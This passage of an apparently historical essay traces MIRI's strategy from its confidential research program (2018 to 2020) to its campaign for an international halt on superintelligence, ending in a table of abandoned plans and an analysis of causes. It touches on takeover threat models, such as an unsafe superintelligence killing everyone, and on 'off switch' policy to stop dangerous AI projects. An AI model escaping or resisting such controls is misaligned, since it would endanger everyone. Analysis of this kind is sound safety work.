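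Soares described the program publicly in November 2018, without giving details. He announced that MIRI would keep most of its new research confidential by default, a return to secrecy five years after it had turned to published mathematics. Results that made AI easier to understand might also make it easier to build, and he thought researchers would work better without constantly worrying about this.

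Secrecy made the program hard for donors to judge. MIRI's fundraiser brought in $2.5 million in 2017, $951,817 in 2018 and $601,120 in 2019. MIRI listed its confidentiality policy among the possible reasons for the decline, along with lower cryptocurrency prices and changes to American tax law. Edward Kmett, a well-known programmer who joined in 2018 and was free to publish, said he felt more pressure because people might judge the whole organisation by his work.

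The program ended after about four years. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. He said they were moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue parts of the program or looked for something new.

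MIRI spent about $7.4 million in 2020, roughly fifteen times its annual spending in early 2011, so the program did not fail for lack of money, which had held back the early Institute. Soares's three explanations are harder to choose between, because most of the work is still unpublished and outsiders cannot check whether the theory was wrong or the team made mistakes. MIRI also continued some of its older mathematical research, so it had given up its leading approach but not all work on the problem.

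### From pessimism to a campaign against superintelligence

MIRI had no new main plan for the next two years. Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that he saw no way out through hard work alone. In November 2021 MIRI began publishing private discussions between its staff and other researchers, including Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky posted that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity "die with dignity", and many readers could not tell how much of this was a joke.

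Yudkowsky set out his reasons more plainly in June 2022 in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. He argued that people would have to make a dangerously powerful AI safe on the first real attempt, that they did not understand what was happening inside large neural networks, and that no AI project had a workable plan. He still thought a pivotal act was necessary, but he no longer saw how anyone would carry one out.

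MIRI found a different kind of hope after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide ban on training the largest AI models, and the public took the danger more seriously than he and his colleagues had expected. Malo Bourgon, who became chief executive in autumn 2023, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024) that MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. He thought it very unlikely that researchers would learn to make such an AI safe in time, and he expected policy and public communication to matter more than research in MIRI's work. Most of MIRI's researchers had answered a poll that same autumn, and their median forecast was that AGI was nine years away.

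Some people disagreed with the change. Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, wrote in a note to the update that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the long run, and that it should try to persuade regulators and AI companies with stronger technical evidence. A reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical work. Another reader welcomed the decision, which they had hoped for.

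MIRI soon stated its aim more bluntly. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI hoped that governments would "hit the brakes" for long enough to find a realistic way forward. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) put the objective under the heading "Shut it Down". MIRI also set up a team to study how governments could do this. In 2025 the team drafted an international agreement and proposed research on an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI projects.

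In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they argue that everyone will die if anyone, even someone with good intentions, builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding. MIRI now calls for a stop to AI development until someone works out how to make AI safe, and says that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency".

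Yudkowsky had argued in 2001 that a ban would fail because a single holdout could defeat it, and MIRI has not shown that he was wrong. In the update, Bourgon conceded that efforts such as MIRI's were very unlikely to save humanity, but said that every other plan MIRI knew of was even less likely to. Yudkowsky had told another AI developer in 2004 not to defend a plan by saying the alternatives were worse. That defence is more reasonable for a campaign than for an AI project, because a failed campaign does not start a superintelligence. A failed campaign can still do harm, for example by pushing AI projects out of public sight, as Yudkowsky had warned in 2001.

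By 2024 Yudkowsky and Soares had also come close to the strategy Wei Dai proposed in 2011. They thought humanity should first become more intelligent, perhaps by copying minds into computers, and leave the problem of making a superintelligence safe to those enhanced people.

| Part of the plan | What the Institute assumed | When MIRI dropped it | What replaced it | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
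| Training its own recruits in rationality | Better reasoning would produce the researchers it needed | 2012 | Workshops for mathematicians | It had enough supporters, and a separate organisation could do the training |
| Building the AI itself | A small private team could do it | Optional from 2013; no longer an aim by 2023 | Research that others could use, then a campaign for a halt | Muehlhauser was not sure MIRI should build it |
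| CEV as the first AI's goal | Programmers could get a complicated goal right the first time | About 2014 to 2016 | A Task AI and a pivotal act | CEV was too hard for a first attempt |
| Proof as the main research | Theorists could extend toy models to a real AI | 2017, though some work continued | Software experiments on new ways to build AI | Powerful AI might arrive soon (given later) |
| Designing a new kind of AI | A small team could find one that people understood | 2020 | A search for other plans | Progress was too slow |
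| Secrecy | Published ideas would help careless builders | Relaxed in 2013, restored by 2018, less important from 2023 | Public warnings | Mathematics attracted academics (2013); the public was willing to listen (2023) |
| Being first | Someone would build AI, and nobody could prevent it | 2023 | A campaign for an international halt | Less hope for research, more for an agreement |

### Weighing the causes

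Technical difficulty is the reason MIRI has given most often since 2020, but it does not explain the first changes. When MIRI made building the AI optional in 2013, it called its first mathematics workshop "surprisingly productive" and expected more progress. It did not say that it had found the problem too hard. Muehlhauser's doubts were about whether MIRI was the right organisation to build an AI. Technical difficulty better explains the later changes, including the move to a Task AI and the end of the confidential program.

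The plan's difficulty would not have ended it if there had been plenty of time. In 2013 Muehlhauser guessed that Friendly AI might take 50 to 150 years, and MIRI's researchers could have gone on working towards it. After deep learning, they could no longer count on having that long, because other people could make AI more capable without the theory that MIRI was trying to find. MIRI's safety methods also did not fit the systems those people built. Yudkowsky had warned in 2006 that something like this might happen, so it did not refute his account of the danger, but it removed most of the reason to think that a small team could build a Friendly AI first.

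Well-funded competitors contributed to the plan's end mainly by shortening the time available. MIRI's account of its history says that its leaders began to worry in 2017 after watching the funding and progress of other AI projects. MIRI gave this explanation later, but it fits Soares's complaint in 2020 that the work was too slow. MIRI's last large program stopped because its leaders lost confidence in it, before companies' spending reached the hundreds of billions of dollars a year that now make a race by a small charity look hopeless.

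Outside criticism probably changed how the organisation was run more than it changed the strategy. GiveWell's objections appeared in May 2012, shortly before MIRI decided to cut its outreach, and Muehlhauser accepted many of the complaints about management. MIRI's 2013 strategy post credited advice from more than twenty outsiders but did not mention GiveWell. The later turn to a limited AI moved somewhat towards Karnofsky's view that a Sovereign AI was too dangerous to start, although Yudkowsky still wanted an AI that acted rather than one that only gave advice.

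Wei Dai, who does not claim to have changed MIRI's mind, wrote in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* that MIRI gave up the plan mainly because of new evidence about its technical difficulty. He regretted this because his other arguments against the plan never became widely accepted, and he thought many of them still applied to the companies racing to build superintelligence.
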